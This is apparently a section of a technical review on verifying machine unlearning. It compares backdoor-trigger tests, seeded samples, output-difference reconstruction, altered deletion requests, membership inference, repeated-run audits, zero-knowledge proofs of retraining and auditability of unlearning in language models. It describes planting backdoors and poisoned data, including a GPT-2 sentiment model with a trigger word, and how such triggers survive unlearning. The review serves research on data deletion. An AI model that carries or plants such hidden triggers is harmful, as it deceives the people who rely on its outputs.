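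The first two rows report the same outcome on opposite scales. In both, the deletion request left out the backdoored samples, so the trigger kept working. *SMS* measures how often the trigger worked, while *TAPE* measures how often a user would have drawn the correct conclusion about the deleted samples, which a user relying on the trigger would never have done.

Full retraining produced the same result, so these scores are not evidence against approximate unlearning in particular. When *SMS* ran VBU on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of request, the trigger's success rate again stayed at 100%.

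*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes the same problem for a model owner who wants to remove an attacker's trigger. If the owner has identified only some of the poisoned samples, retraining without them fails because the new model still learns the trigger from the rest.

*SMS* also rejects MIB for approximate methods when the request does include the backdoored samples. This objection depends on the decline curves, so it is only as strong as the evidence they give about the genuine samples.

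*EVE* seems to show the opposite, since MIB scores 100% under VBU on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (another set of photographs), and 92.89% on CelebA. The paper does not specify which samples the provider deleted in the MIB runs. They were most likely backdoored, as in most of the MIB tests in *TAPE*, and "misclassified" most likely means that images with the trigger no longer received the target label. If so, a high score means that the trigger stopped working after VBU, as the decline curves also show, and provides no information about genuine samples.

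Two of the scores that *EVE* presents as results for VBU need some caution because they match scores reported earlier for SISA. MIB's 92.89% on CelebA is identical to its score after SISA on the same dataset in *SMS*, where the number meant that the trigger still worked. The 84.40% for *TAPE*'s own method on STL-10 is identical to the score *TAPE* reported for SISA. The matches could be coincidences, but if the numbers came from the earlier experiments, they are not measurements of VBU.

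The three papers are also not independent of one another, because they share three authors, Weiqi Wang, Zhiyi Tian and Shui Yu. Each paper proposes an alternative to backdoor tests, so the authors had an interest in showing where those tests fail. The papers used image datasets with at most ten classes and ran only one backdoor method, MIB. They did not test Athena's random triggers or its statistical cut-off. The work by Li and colleagues matters partly because it comes from a different group that had no verification method of its own to promote.

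### When the trigger outlasts the adjustment

Pawelczyk and colleagues, another independent group, found cases where planted data were unusually hard to remove. They altered 1.5% of a training set, then tried to delete exactly those samples with eight approximate methods, allowing each up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. No method removed every kind of planted data they tested.

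Their experiment on a language model is the closest to a user's trigger. They fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the training reviews that contained a chosen word, such as "Disney", they replaced the correct judgement with a wrong answer. The model learned to give this answer whenever the word appeared. None of the six approximate methods they tried removed the response as completely as retraining.

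That standard is stricter than the one a user applies. A model passes Athena's test if it returns few enough target labels, so a method could fall short of retraining and still pass. But if the trigger still often produces the target label, the user may accuse a provider that tried to comply.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers slightly changed 1.5% of the training images, without changing their labels, so that the model would misclassify one particular test image. Gradient ascent reduced this effect in the image network but did not help much with GPT-2. SCRUB failed to remove the effect, although it did remove a visible patch in Li and colleagues' experiment, where 10% of the training images carried the patch and were relabelled to the same class. A user's trigger looks more like the patch but appears in far fewer samples.

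Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for why planted data can be hard to remove. The first is that planted samples move the model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary samples, so an adjustment with a limited budget cannot move the parameters fully back. They checked this with logistic regression, which has a single best solution for each dataset, so the distance between two solutions is well defined. Removing planted samples shifted the solution much further than removing random clean ones.

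The second explanation is that planted samples move the parameters in a direction that ordinary samples hardly affect. In the researchers' linear regression, the change needed to remove the planted data was almost at right angles to the changes produced by further training on clean data.

A simple classifier shows how this could happen with a pixel trigger. Suppose the model gives each class a score by multiplying every pixel's value $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adding up the results. In ordinary training, one image changes the weight $w_j$ by an amount proportional to

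$$(\text{predicted probability} - \text{correct value}) \times x_j$$

Suppose the trigger consists of four corner pixels that have the value 0 in every remaining image. Further training on those images never changes the weights for these pixels, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by its pixel's value. The trigger therefore keeps its full effect on the scores however long the provider continues training. Gradient ascent on the backdoored samples changes these weights at every step, because the same pixels are bright in those samples.

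This helps reconcile the two sets of results. VBU and gradient ascent use the deleted samples directly, so they can weaken the trigger link immediately. Fine-tuning on only the remaining data may hardly weaken it. In Athena's experiments, too, four passes over new photographs weakened the triggers only slightly. In real photographs few pixels are always zero, and a deep network mixes all its inputs, so the separation is less clean than in the example. This explanation also doesn't account for every result, since gradient ascent did little for GPT-2.

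Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested samples that lie somewhere between backdoored and genuine ones. They added random noise to some training images, too faint to see, and left the labels unchanged. The noise teaches the model no rule such as "this pattern means dog", but it leaves a slight trace in the parameters. For each image, they compared the noise $\xi$ with the gradient $g$, which describes how the model's loss would change if someone altered the pixels of the clean image:

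$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model does not depend on the noise, $I$ follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of zero. If the model trained on the noisy image and is still influenced by it, the average is above zero.

A standard membership inference test suggested that most of the eight methods had deleted the noisy images, but the noise test showed that none had removed them completely. A membership score close to that of a retrained model is therefore weak evidence of deletion when the membership test detects little. The noise test is more sensitive, but it requires gradients, which a user who sees only predicted labels does not have.

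Wrong labels can also be hard to unlearn, even without a trigger. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reports an experiment that swapped the labels of some images between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks. None of the unlearning methods tested completely undid the damage, although some reduced it.

Li and colleagues tested unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 with both backdoor triggers and swapped labels, and success on one test did not predict success on the other. First-order and second-order updates stopped the trigger from working but failed to remove the influence of 2,500 swapped labels. Both updates did better with 5,000 swapped labels, so the outcome also depends on how much the provider deletes. Two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, which the researchers label FCS and NIU, were among the most effective methods against swapped labels, but neither removed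 the backdoor. After FCS, the trigger still worked about 35% of the time.

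## Tests that try to reach the genuine samples or the deletion procedure

A provider that removes a trigger may still fail to remove other data, so the user needs evidence about the genuine samples themselves or about how the provider produced the new model. Researchers have proposed several tests for this, most of which need more access or more cooperation from the provider than a trigger test does:

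| Test | What it measures | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds (*SMS*) | Whether the model still reproduces a secret mark in the genuine samples | A user, if the provider changes its training |
| Output differences (*TAPE*) | How the model's outputs changed after the request | A user who sees class probabilities and can imitate the model |
| Altered requests (*EVE*) | Whether processing the request flips chosen predictions | A user who can estimate the model's gradients |
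| Membership inference | Whether deleted samples still look like training data | A user, though stronger versions need the model's internals |
| Repeated-run audit | Whether deleted samples differ from never-used ones over many runs | The provider, or an auditor with its code and data |
| Proof of retraining | Whether the provider trained without the deleted samples | The provider writes the proof and users check it |

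### Seeds inside the genuine samples

A trigger test relies on extra samples with false labels. *SMS* marks the genuine samples instead and leaves their labels alone. Before submitting a photograph $x$, the user blends a small secret pattern $s$, called a seed, into it:

$$x_s = (1-v)\otimes x + v \otimes s$$

Here $v$ sets how strongly the seed shows at each pixel, and $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In one example, the seed was a small digit 7 in the bottom right corner of a photograph of a dog.

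Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn the seed, because the seed does not help it predict the label. The provider therefore has to train the model on a second task, which is to reconstruct each input image. The two tasks share most of the network's layers, and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

$$\alpha_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{primary}} + \alpha_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

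The first loss measures errors in the predicted labels, and the second measures how far the reconstruction is from the input. The user trains a small classifier to tell their seeded photographs from the unseeded originals. To check deletion, they submit the seeded photographs to the provider's model and run this classifier on the returned reconstructions.

*SMS* tested this by deleting several genuine samples, a deletion that a planted trigger cannot verify. The table shows how often the classifier found the seed.

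| Dataset | Before deletion | After full retraining | After SISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.67% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA | 95.38% | 2.05% | 3.41% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 100% for CIFAR-10 before deletion.) Seed detection also fell to zero on CIFAR-10 under variational Bayesian unlearning (VBU).

For exact unlearning, this method improves on triggers because the seed is part of the sample. A provider that removes the sample from the training set also removes the seed, and the user can check a request to delete a few photographs.

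Most of the burden falls on the provider, which has to add the reconstruction task and let users see the reconstructions. Adding the task made training about 40% slower than ordinary training in these experiments. A provider that intends to ignore deletion requests has little reason to agree to these requirements.

Seeds are also hard to hide from the provider without making the test miss more of them. The CIFAR-10 classifier found 97.67% of seeds at full strength, but only 65.67% at a strength of 0.2, where the digit is almost invisible.

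The method also depends on the network being unable to copy a seed it has never trained on. The user submits a photograph that already contains the seed, so a network that reconstructed any image well would return the seed even if it had never trained on that user's data. In the main experiments, only 0.6% of the training samples carried seeds, and the retrained networks did not reproduce them. If every user planted seeds, the network might learn to copy small patterns in general, and users would then wrongly accuse providers that had deleted their data.

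### Why losing the seed does not prove that the sample is gone

For approximate unlearning, *SMS* offers a theoretical argument based on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $z$ be the network's internal representation of an input and $y$ its label. With ten classes, $z$ can carry at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the label. It has to carry far more about the whole seeded image to reconstruct it, so

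$$I(z; y) \ll I(z; x_s)$$

*SMS* concludes that removing the seed requires removing these information-rich features from the model, and that any label-level information about the sample must already be gone by then.

The inequality is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The seed is only a small part of the seeded image. The information that $z$ carries about the photograph and the seed together splits into two terms:

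$$I(z; x, s) = I(z; s) + I(z; x \mid s)$$

If $z$ loses all its information about the seed, the first term becomes zero, but this puts no limit on the second. For example, $z$ could lose all 10 of its bits about the seed and still carry 1,000 bits about the photograph.

Another problem is that these terms measure how well the network represents the image it is currently given, which it can do without having trained on that image. A model retrained without a deleted photograph would therefore also have a large $I(z; x)$ for it, so the quantity does not track what the model remembers from training.

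A provider could erase the seed by adjusting only the layers that produce the reconstruction. The shared layers and the layers that predict labels would stay unchanged, keeping everything they had learned from the user's photographs. *SMS* acknowledges that a dishonest provider might erase the seed and leave the rest of the sample's influence intact, and suggests hiding seeds in an image's texture to tie the two more closely together. Nobody has shown that this would be enough, so under approximate unlearning, a lost seed still does not show that the rest of the sample's influence is gone.

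### Reconstructing deleted samples from a change in outputs

Users often decide to delete data that they submitted without any mark. *TAPE* is meant for this case. The user queries the model with a set of their own samples before the request, queries it again afterwards with the same samples, and subtracts one set of outputs from the other:

$$\delta = \hat{Y}_{\text{before}} - \hat{Y}_{\text{after}}$$

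The outputs are the probabilities the model gives each class, so predicted labels alone are not enough. With 250 photographs and ten classes, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, $\delta$ is a list of 2,500 numbers. *TAPE* tries to reconstruct the deleted samples from this list, on the reasoning that removing a photograph's influence must leave some trace of the photograph in $\delta$.

The user first needs examples of what such differences look like. They imitate the provider's deletion on a copy of the model, one sample at a time, using

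$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{x \in D_f} \nabla \ell(x;\theta)$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set and $m$ the number of samples deleted. This is a single step of gradient ascent. The user then trains a network, the reconstructor, to turn each difference into the sample that caused it, and a second network to judge whether a reconstruction matches a given sample. For requests that cover several samples, the user estimates each one's influence and divides $\delta$ among them in proportion.

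The formula uses the provider's parameters $\theta$, which an ordinary user cannot see. *TAPE* assumes that the user knows the unlearning algorithm and can build a model with the same architecture, if necessary by inferring it from queries.

| Dataset (SISA) | Samples deleted | Similarity of reconstruction to original | Deleted samples recognised as deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.973 | 97.44% |
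| STL-10 | 2 | 0.174 | 84.40% |

The last column counts only samples that the provider really deleted. A test that labeled every sample "deleted" would score 100%, so these scores need to be reported with a false positive rate, which the formula does not include.

The cosine similarity scores raise a further doubt. Cosine similarity is 1 for images that are identical except for overall brightness and 0 for images whose pixel vectors are orthogonal. On STL-10 the reconstructions barely resembled the originals, yet the test recognised 84.40% of the deletions, so it must have relied on something other than accurate reconstructions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the high score on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence of accurate reconstruction than it seems, because two images of unrelated random pixels would already have a similarity of about 0.75.

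*TAPE* includes an experiment showing that its test can indicate a successful deletion while the user's original photographs remain in the training data. To make the samples easier to reconstruct, the user may alter them slightly before submitting the deletion request. In this experiment, the researchers left an unaltered copy of each sample in the remaining data. The test could hardly detect the removal of the altered versions when the alterations were small, but its score rose sharply when they were larger. The score correctly reflected that removal, but a user would have been wrong to conclude that the original photographs were gone too.

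$\delta$ measures what the update changed, but the user wants to know how much of the data's influence remains. An update that removed only a tenth of a photograph's influence might produce a fainter difference of the same shape. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so if the reconstruction became proportionally fainter, the score would not change. A service that keeps training on new uploads also changes its outputs for reasons unrelated to the deletion request.

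### Altering the deletion request

*EVE* also starts only when the user asks for deletion. The user picks target photographs that the model has never trained on and classifies correctly with high confidence. They alter the samples in the deletion request so that processing the request will make the model misclassify the targets. For example, deleting altered photographs of cars might make the model stop recognising a particular photograph of a bird. If the model misclassifies the targets after the request, the user concludes that the provider carried it out.

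To find the right alteration, the user compares two directions in which the model's parameters could move. One would make the model misclassify the targets:

$$a = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u\big((x_t, y \ne y_t);\theta\big)$$

The other is the direction in which the provider's unlearning method will push the parameters when it processes the altered samples $x_i + \delta_i$:

$$b = \sum_i \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u\big((x_i+\delta_i, y_i);\theta\big)$$

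The user changes $\delta$ step by step to minimise

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the two directions coincide and 1 when they are at right angles. This is called gradient matching. When $\phi$ is small, each step that the provider takes to unlearn the samples also pushes the targets towards a wrong label. A limit on the size of $\delta$ keeps the altered photographs close to the originals.

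The user and the provider have to agree on the unlearning algorithm, and the user needs the model's gradients. *EVE* suggests that users without access to the model could estimate the gradients with model-stealing techniques, which build an imitation of a model from its answers.

After VBU, the model misclassified 100% of the targets on all four image datasets. The rate was also 100% for SalUn and a Hessian-based method. However, the deletion requests were large, covering 2% of the training data on most datasets and at least 0.5% on the rest. On CIFAR-10, 2% is 1,000 images, about ten times as many as one of Athena's simulated users contributed.

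*EVE* tests whether enough targets have flipped by comparing the error rate with that of random guessing, which is 90% for ten classes, using the same kind of t-test as MIB. The formula fails when every target flips, which is the result *EVE* reports. The measured variance is then zero and the test is passed after two queries, although a model that was wrong 90% of the time would pass by luck in 81% of cases. An exact binomial calculation requires 29 flipped targets for 5% significance. The weakness matters little in practice, because an untouched model would classify nearly all the targets correctly, so even a few flips would suggest that something had changed.

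The update flips the targets by pushing the parameters in a chosen direction, and it can do this long before the model loses what it learned from the user's photographs. The provider is also unlearning $x_i + \delta_i$, which the model never trained on. Matching that sample's gradient to the targets may turn the update away from the direction that would best remove the original photograph. The main experiments measure flipped targets, accuracy and running time, none of which shows whether the originals still influence the model. A score of 100% is therefore good evidence that the provider ran an update on the submitted samples, but not that the update removed all the influence of the originals.

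*EVE* works only with approximate unlearning. A provider that retrains uses the request only to decide which samples to leave out, so the alterations never affect the model and its predictions on the targets do not change. The user would then wrongly accuse the provider of ignoring the request. Providers also have a reason to refuse altered samples, because a malicious user could use the same technique to make the model misclassify other people's photographs.

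Xu and colleagues look for a similar side effect but prepare it before training. According to *EVE*, the user creates influential sample pairs, each with a "trigger sample" in the training data and a "reaction sample" that the user queries later. (A trigger sample here is a whole sample, not a pattern added to one.) The model's answer on the reaction sample depends on whether it has trained on the trigger sample, so a changed answer suggests that the provider has unlearned the trigger sample. As with a backdoor, this is evidence about the samples in the pair, and the user can extend it to the rest of the request only by assuming that the provider removed everything together.

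### Membership inference on the deleted samples

Users can apply membership inference directly to the genuine samples, so it needs no marks or altered requests. Its weakness is that deletion lowers the score only slightly. On MNIST, as already mentioned, it fell from 63.86% to 57.61%. In the *SMS* experiments, after SISA had removed the samples completely, their score fell from 77.43% to 68.43% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.37% to 53.93% on CelebA.

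If these scores are the share of samples the test judges to be training data, a user on MNIST would need about 380 deleted samples to tell the two rates apart 80% of the time with a 5% false accusation rate. The user would also need to know in advance that a retrained model scores 57.61%, which only the provider can measure.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, raise a more basic objection. A membership test learns to separate two groups, samples that the model trained on and samples that it has never encountered. Deleted samples may belong to neither. Gradient ascent, for example, pushes the model away from a sample, which can leave the sample looking stranger to the model than any new photograph would. If a test trained on the first two groups fails to recognise such a sample as training data, the failure may only mean that the test was never designed for it. Sun and colleagues derive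 an upper bound on the test's error in which this mismatch appears as an extra term,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_\infty(\mathcal{F}_t \,\|\, \mathcal{F}_u)}$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the distribution of the features that the test trained on, $\mathcal{F}_u$ is the distribution for the deleted samples, and $D_\infty$ measures how far apart they are. Training the test on more samples does not shrink this term.

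Their alternative, statistical membership inference (SMI), gives up on judging each sample. It treats the deleted samples as a mixture of training samples ($m$) and unseen samples ($n$) and estimates the unseen share $\rho$:

$$\mathcal{F}_u \approx (1-\rho)\mathcal{F}_m + \rho\,\mathcal{F}_n$$

Suppose an internal feature of the network averages 10 on training samples, 2 on unseen samples and 4 on the deleted ones. The average for the deleted samples has moved six of the eight units towards the unseen average, so $\rho = 0.75$. SMI does this with many features at once and compares their spread as well as their averages. A variant called SMI-M uses a more stable measure of the distance between the distributions. The table shows its estimates of $\rho$ for two of the experiments.

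| Model | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 5% deleted | ResNet-50 on CINIC-10, 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Fully retrained | 89.84% | 92.27% |
| SCRUB | 76.34% | 63.27% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.01% | 68.66% |
| Fisher forgetting (adds noise to the parameters) | 32.51% | 44.98% |

The correct value for a retrained model is 100%, so SMI-M is eight to ten points too low even when deletion is perfect. It was still closer than the older membership tests in most comparisons, and the gaps between retraining and the approximate methods are large enough to suggest that these methods did not remove all of the deleted data's influence.

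The critique also applies to SMI. If deleted samples look unlike both training samples and unseen ones, no mixture of the two groups describes them correctly. In the example above, a method that pushed the average feature down to 0 would give $\rho = 1.25$. SMI caps the estimate at 1, so these samples would appear perfectly forgotten, although anyone could distinguish them from unseen samples.

SMI is fast. One audit with SMI-M took about four seconds, while training a single shadow model (an imitation of the provider's model that many membership tests rely on) took 41 minutes. But SMI requires access to the network's internal features and samples that the auditor knows to be in or out of the training set, and its estimates stabilize only at about 200 deleted samples. These requirements suit it to a provider or an official auditor. Because $\rho$ describes the whole group, SMI cannot show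 whether the model has forgotten one particular photograph.

### Auditing the method over many runs

An auditor who can repeat the deletion does not have to know in advance how a retrained model scores. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built their audit of certified and uncertified methods this way. They set aside $m$ batches of ordinary training samples, with no triggers or false labels, and repeated four steps:

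1. Choose half of the batches at random and train a model on these together with the rest of the training data.
2. Run the unlearning method to delete the chosen half.
3. Look only at the unlearned model, and guess for some of the batches whether the model had trained on them and then unlearned them, or had never trained on them.
4. Count the correct guesses.

If the method works perfectly, deleted batches look just like batches the model never used, and the auditor guesses right half the time on average. A consistently higher score means some trace of the deleted samples survived.

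To make good guesses, the auditor first does calibration runs. For each sample, they record the probability that the unlearned model assigns to the correct label, and they group the values by whether the model had trained on that sample. They transform the probabilities to spread out values near 0 and 1, then fit a bell curve to each group. In the scored runs, they check which curve fits the new value better and abstain on batches where the answer is unclear.

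A simple case shows how a score becomes a lower bound on ε. Suppose there are only two batches, and the model trained on one of them and then unlearned it. Under a guarantee of ε with δ = 0, the unlearned model is within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of a retrained one whichever batch it was. The two possible unlearned models are therefore within a factor $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other, and no guesser can be right more often than

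$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}$$

If the auditor is right 90% of the time, $e^{2\varepsilon}$ must be at least 9, so ε is at least 1.1. The auditor cannot establish a very large ε with two batches, because that would require guessing almost perfectly over an enormous number of runs. With thousands of batches, a high score is so unlikely by chance that a few runs can be enough.

The researchers tested the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 4,500 single-image batches and making 3,000 guesses per run. They also tested a model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The lower bounds hold with 95% confidence.

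| Method | CIFAR-100, deleted images chosen at random | CIFAR-100, deleted images mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

The bounds on CIFAR-100 were high even where simply comparing accuracy on deleted and test images would have raised little concern. After fine-tuning and gradient ascent on randomly chosen images, the models classified 59% of the deleted images correctly, only five or six points more than for test images. The Hessian-based update comes with a certificate that assumes a convex loss. The researchers applied it to a network whose loss is not convex, and the high bound shows that the certificate provides little assurance in that case.

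The bound was about zero for model clipping, a certified method that repeatedly limits the size of the parameters and adds noise. This fits the certificate but does not confirm it, because the bound stayed at about zero even when the researchers weakened the guarantee to ε = 100,000, which permits practically anything. Gradient ascent on Shakespeare, which has no certificate, received a bound of only 0.17. In two simpler tests with convex losses, methods certified at ε = 100 received bounds of about 1.1 and 11.1. A low bound may therefore just mean that the auditor's guesses were poor, although a high bound is strong evidence against a method.

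Of the tests that examine a model's answers, this one provides the most direct evidence about genuine samples, but no user could carry it out. The auditor has to choose the training data, know the initial parameters and the order of the batches, and run the provider's training and unlearning code repeatedly. Testing each uncertified method took 60 runs. For model clipping, the researchers used six batches of 750 images, which can be split in half in 20 ways by choosing three batches. With 50 calibration runs for each choice and 100 scored runs, each setting took 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning. For a small model, a provider could do this, as could a regulator with access to the provider's code and data. Either would learn whether the method can delete ordinary samples, but not whether the provider applied it to a particular user's request.

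### Cryptographic proofs of retraining

A provider could answer that remaining question by proving what it computed. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a provider can use one to show that it trained a model correctly while keeping the model and the data secret. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends such proofs to deletion by retraining.

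At the start, the provider publishes commitments to the training data and the model. A commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about its contents but prevents the provider from changing them later. After a deletion request, the provider gives each sample a secret bit $b_i$, which is 0 if the sample is to be deleted and 1 if it stays. It then retrains the model with the bits built into the calculation. In linear regression, each training step changes the weight $w_j$ in proportion to

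$$\frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i} x_{i,j}\, b_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i), \qquad \hat N = \sum_i b_i$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is feature $j$ of sample $i$, $y_i$ is its correct value and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction. A deleted sample contributes exactly zero to every step. The provider commits to the new model and proves that it followed this calculation. The same technique can mask part of a sample, such as the pixels that show someone's face.

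The proof covers every sample in the request, genuine or backdoored, so the user does not have to infer from the backdoored samples whether the genuine ones were deleted. But it applies only to the committed model, so the user also needs some assurance that the service answers queries from that model and not from an older copy.

Thudi and colleagues showed that a provider can pick batches whose updates imitate those of the deleted data, and a proof of correct computation would not prevent this. Wang and colleagues therefore stop the provider from choosing batches by drawing them with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that others can check. With 1,024 samples and batches of ten, this reduces the number of batches the provider can search for a good imitation from about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ to the 103 it is given in each pass over the data. Wang and colleagues show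 that this makes forgery much less likely, though they do not calculate how likely it remains.

Near-duplicates are harder to handle. If another user's photograph produces almost the same gradient as the deleted one, retraining on it can have almost the same effect on the model. The provider can prove whether such samples exist, but removing them would mean deleting another user's data without their request. Wang and colleagues leave this as an open problem. Under the usual definition of exact unlearning, retraining on the other user's photograph is not a failure, because that photograph is part of the remaining data.

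The greatest obstacle is cost. Wang and colleagues measured a single training step on 50 samples:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Proving a step of linear regression | 0.37 s |
| Proving a step of a small neural network | 0.94 s |
| Proving the check for near-duplicates | 0.62 s |
| Checking a proof | 0.2 s |
| One-time setup | 8.9 s |

The user has little work to do, since the proof is 192 bytes and the time to check it does not grow with the length of training. The provider's work grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Training on 50,000 images for 50 passes in batches of 50 takes 50,000 steps, which at 0.94 seconds each means 13 hours of proving. The demonstration covers only toy models, and the network in this test had four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, or about 40 parameters. ResNet-18, the network in many of the experiments above, has about 11 million. If proving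 time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the proof would take about 400 years on the same desktop computer. Faster proof systems and hardware would reduce this a great deal, and a provider that uses SISA would only have to prove the retraining of the affected shards.

### Evidence of deletion from language models

Retraining is even less practical for large language models, so providers are likely to adjust them. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, asked whether a provider that does so can give users any evidence of deletion. For each deleted or retained text, the provider compares the probabilities that the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$ assign to the words (strictly, to tokens, which are words or parts of words):

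$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\Big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the answer and $A$ is the set of the answer's tokens. A large $G$ means the unlearned model assigns the answer a much lower probability than the original model did. Tiwary and colleagues call a method auditable if $G$ separates deleted texts from retained ones. They measure this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen deleted text has a larger $G$ than a randomly chosen retained text. This probability is 50% when $G$ carries no information about which texts were deleted.

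They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and on MUSE, which uses news and books. Besides auditability, they checked whether the model stopped giving the deleted answers, whether it kept its other knowledge, and whether outsiders could notice that it had unlearned something. On TOFU, no method met all four criteria. Three failed on auditability, and the only one that preserved enough of the model's other knowledge also revealed to outsiders what the model had unlearned. Xue and colleagues had already warned in their survey that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another.

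Two of the criteria can conflict. The provider needs a visible difference on the deleted texts to show that it acted, but a stranger can use the same difference to infer that someone asked to have those texts removed. In principle, the provider can show that it acted without revealing the request, because it compares the current model with the earlier one, while a stranger sees only the current one.

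Tiwary and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model until $G$ reaches about 6 on the deleted texts and stays near 0 on the retained ones. A gap of 6 means the probability of a typical token has fallen by a factor of about 400. The audit score on TOFU rose by more than 30 percentage points for the three methods that had not been auditable.

This makes the score much weaker as evidence. A provider that trains a model to produce a large gap will find one, even if the texts still influence the model in other ways. The score also increases as the model differs more from the original, although deletion requires similarity to a retrained model. A retrained model might still assign a fairly high probability to a deleted answer if other texts contain the same facts. The user cannot check the score either, because calculating it requires both the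 original model and the unlearned one.

The second stage, GapVeil, hides the gap from outsiders. The original model drafts an answer, and the system computes $G$ for the draft. If the gap is too large, it rejects the draft and has the original model write another without the rejected draft's words. On average, this improved the scores for forgetting, retained knowledge and secrecy. The provider still keeps the original model, with everything it learned from the deleted texts, and uses it to write every answer.
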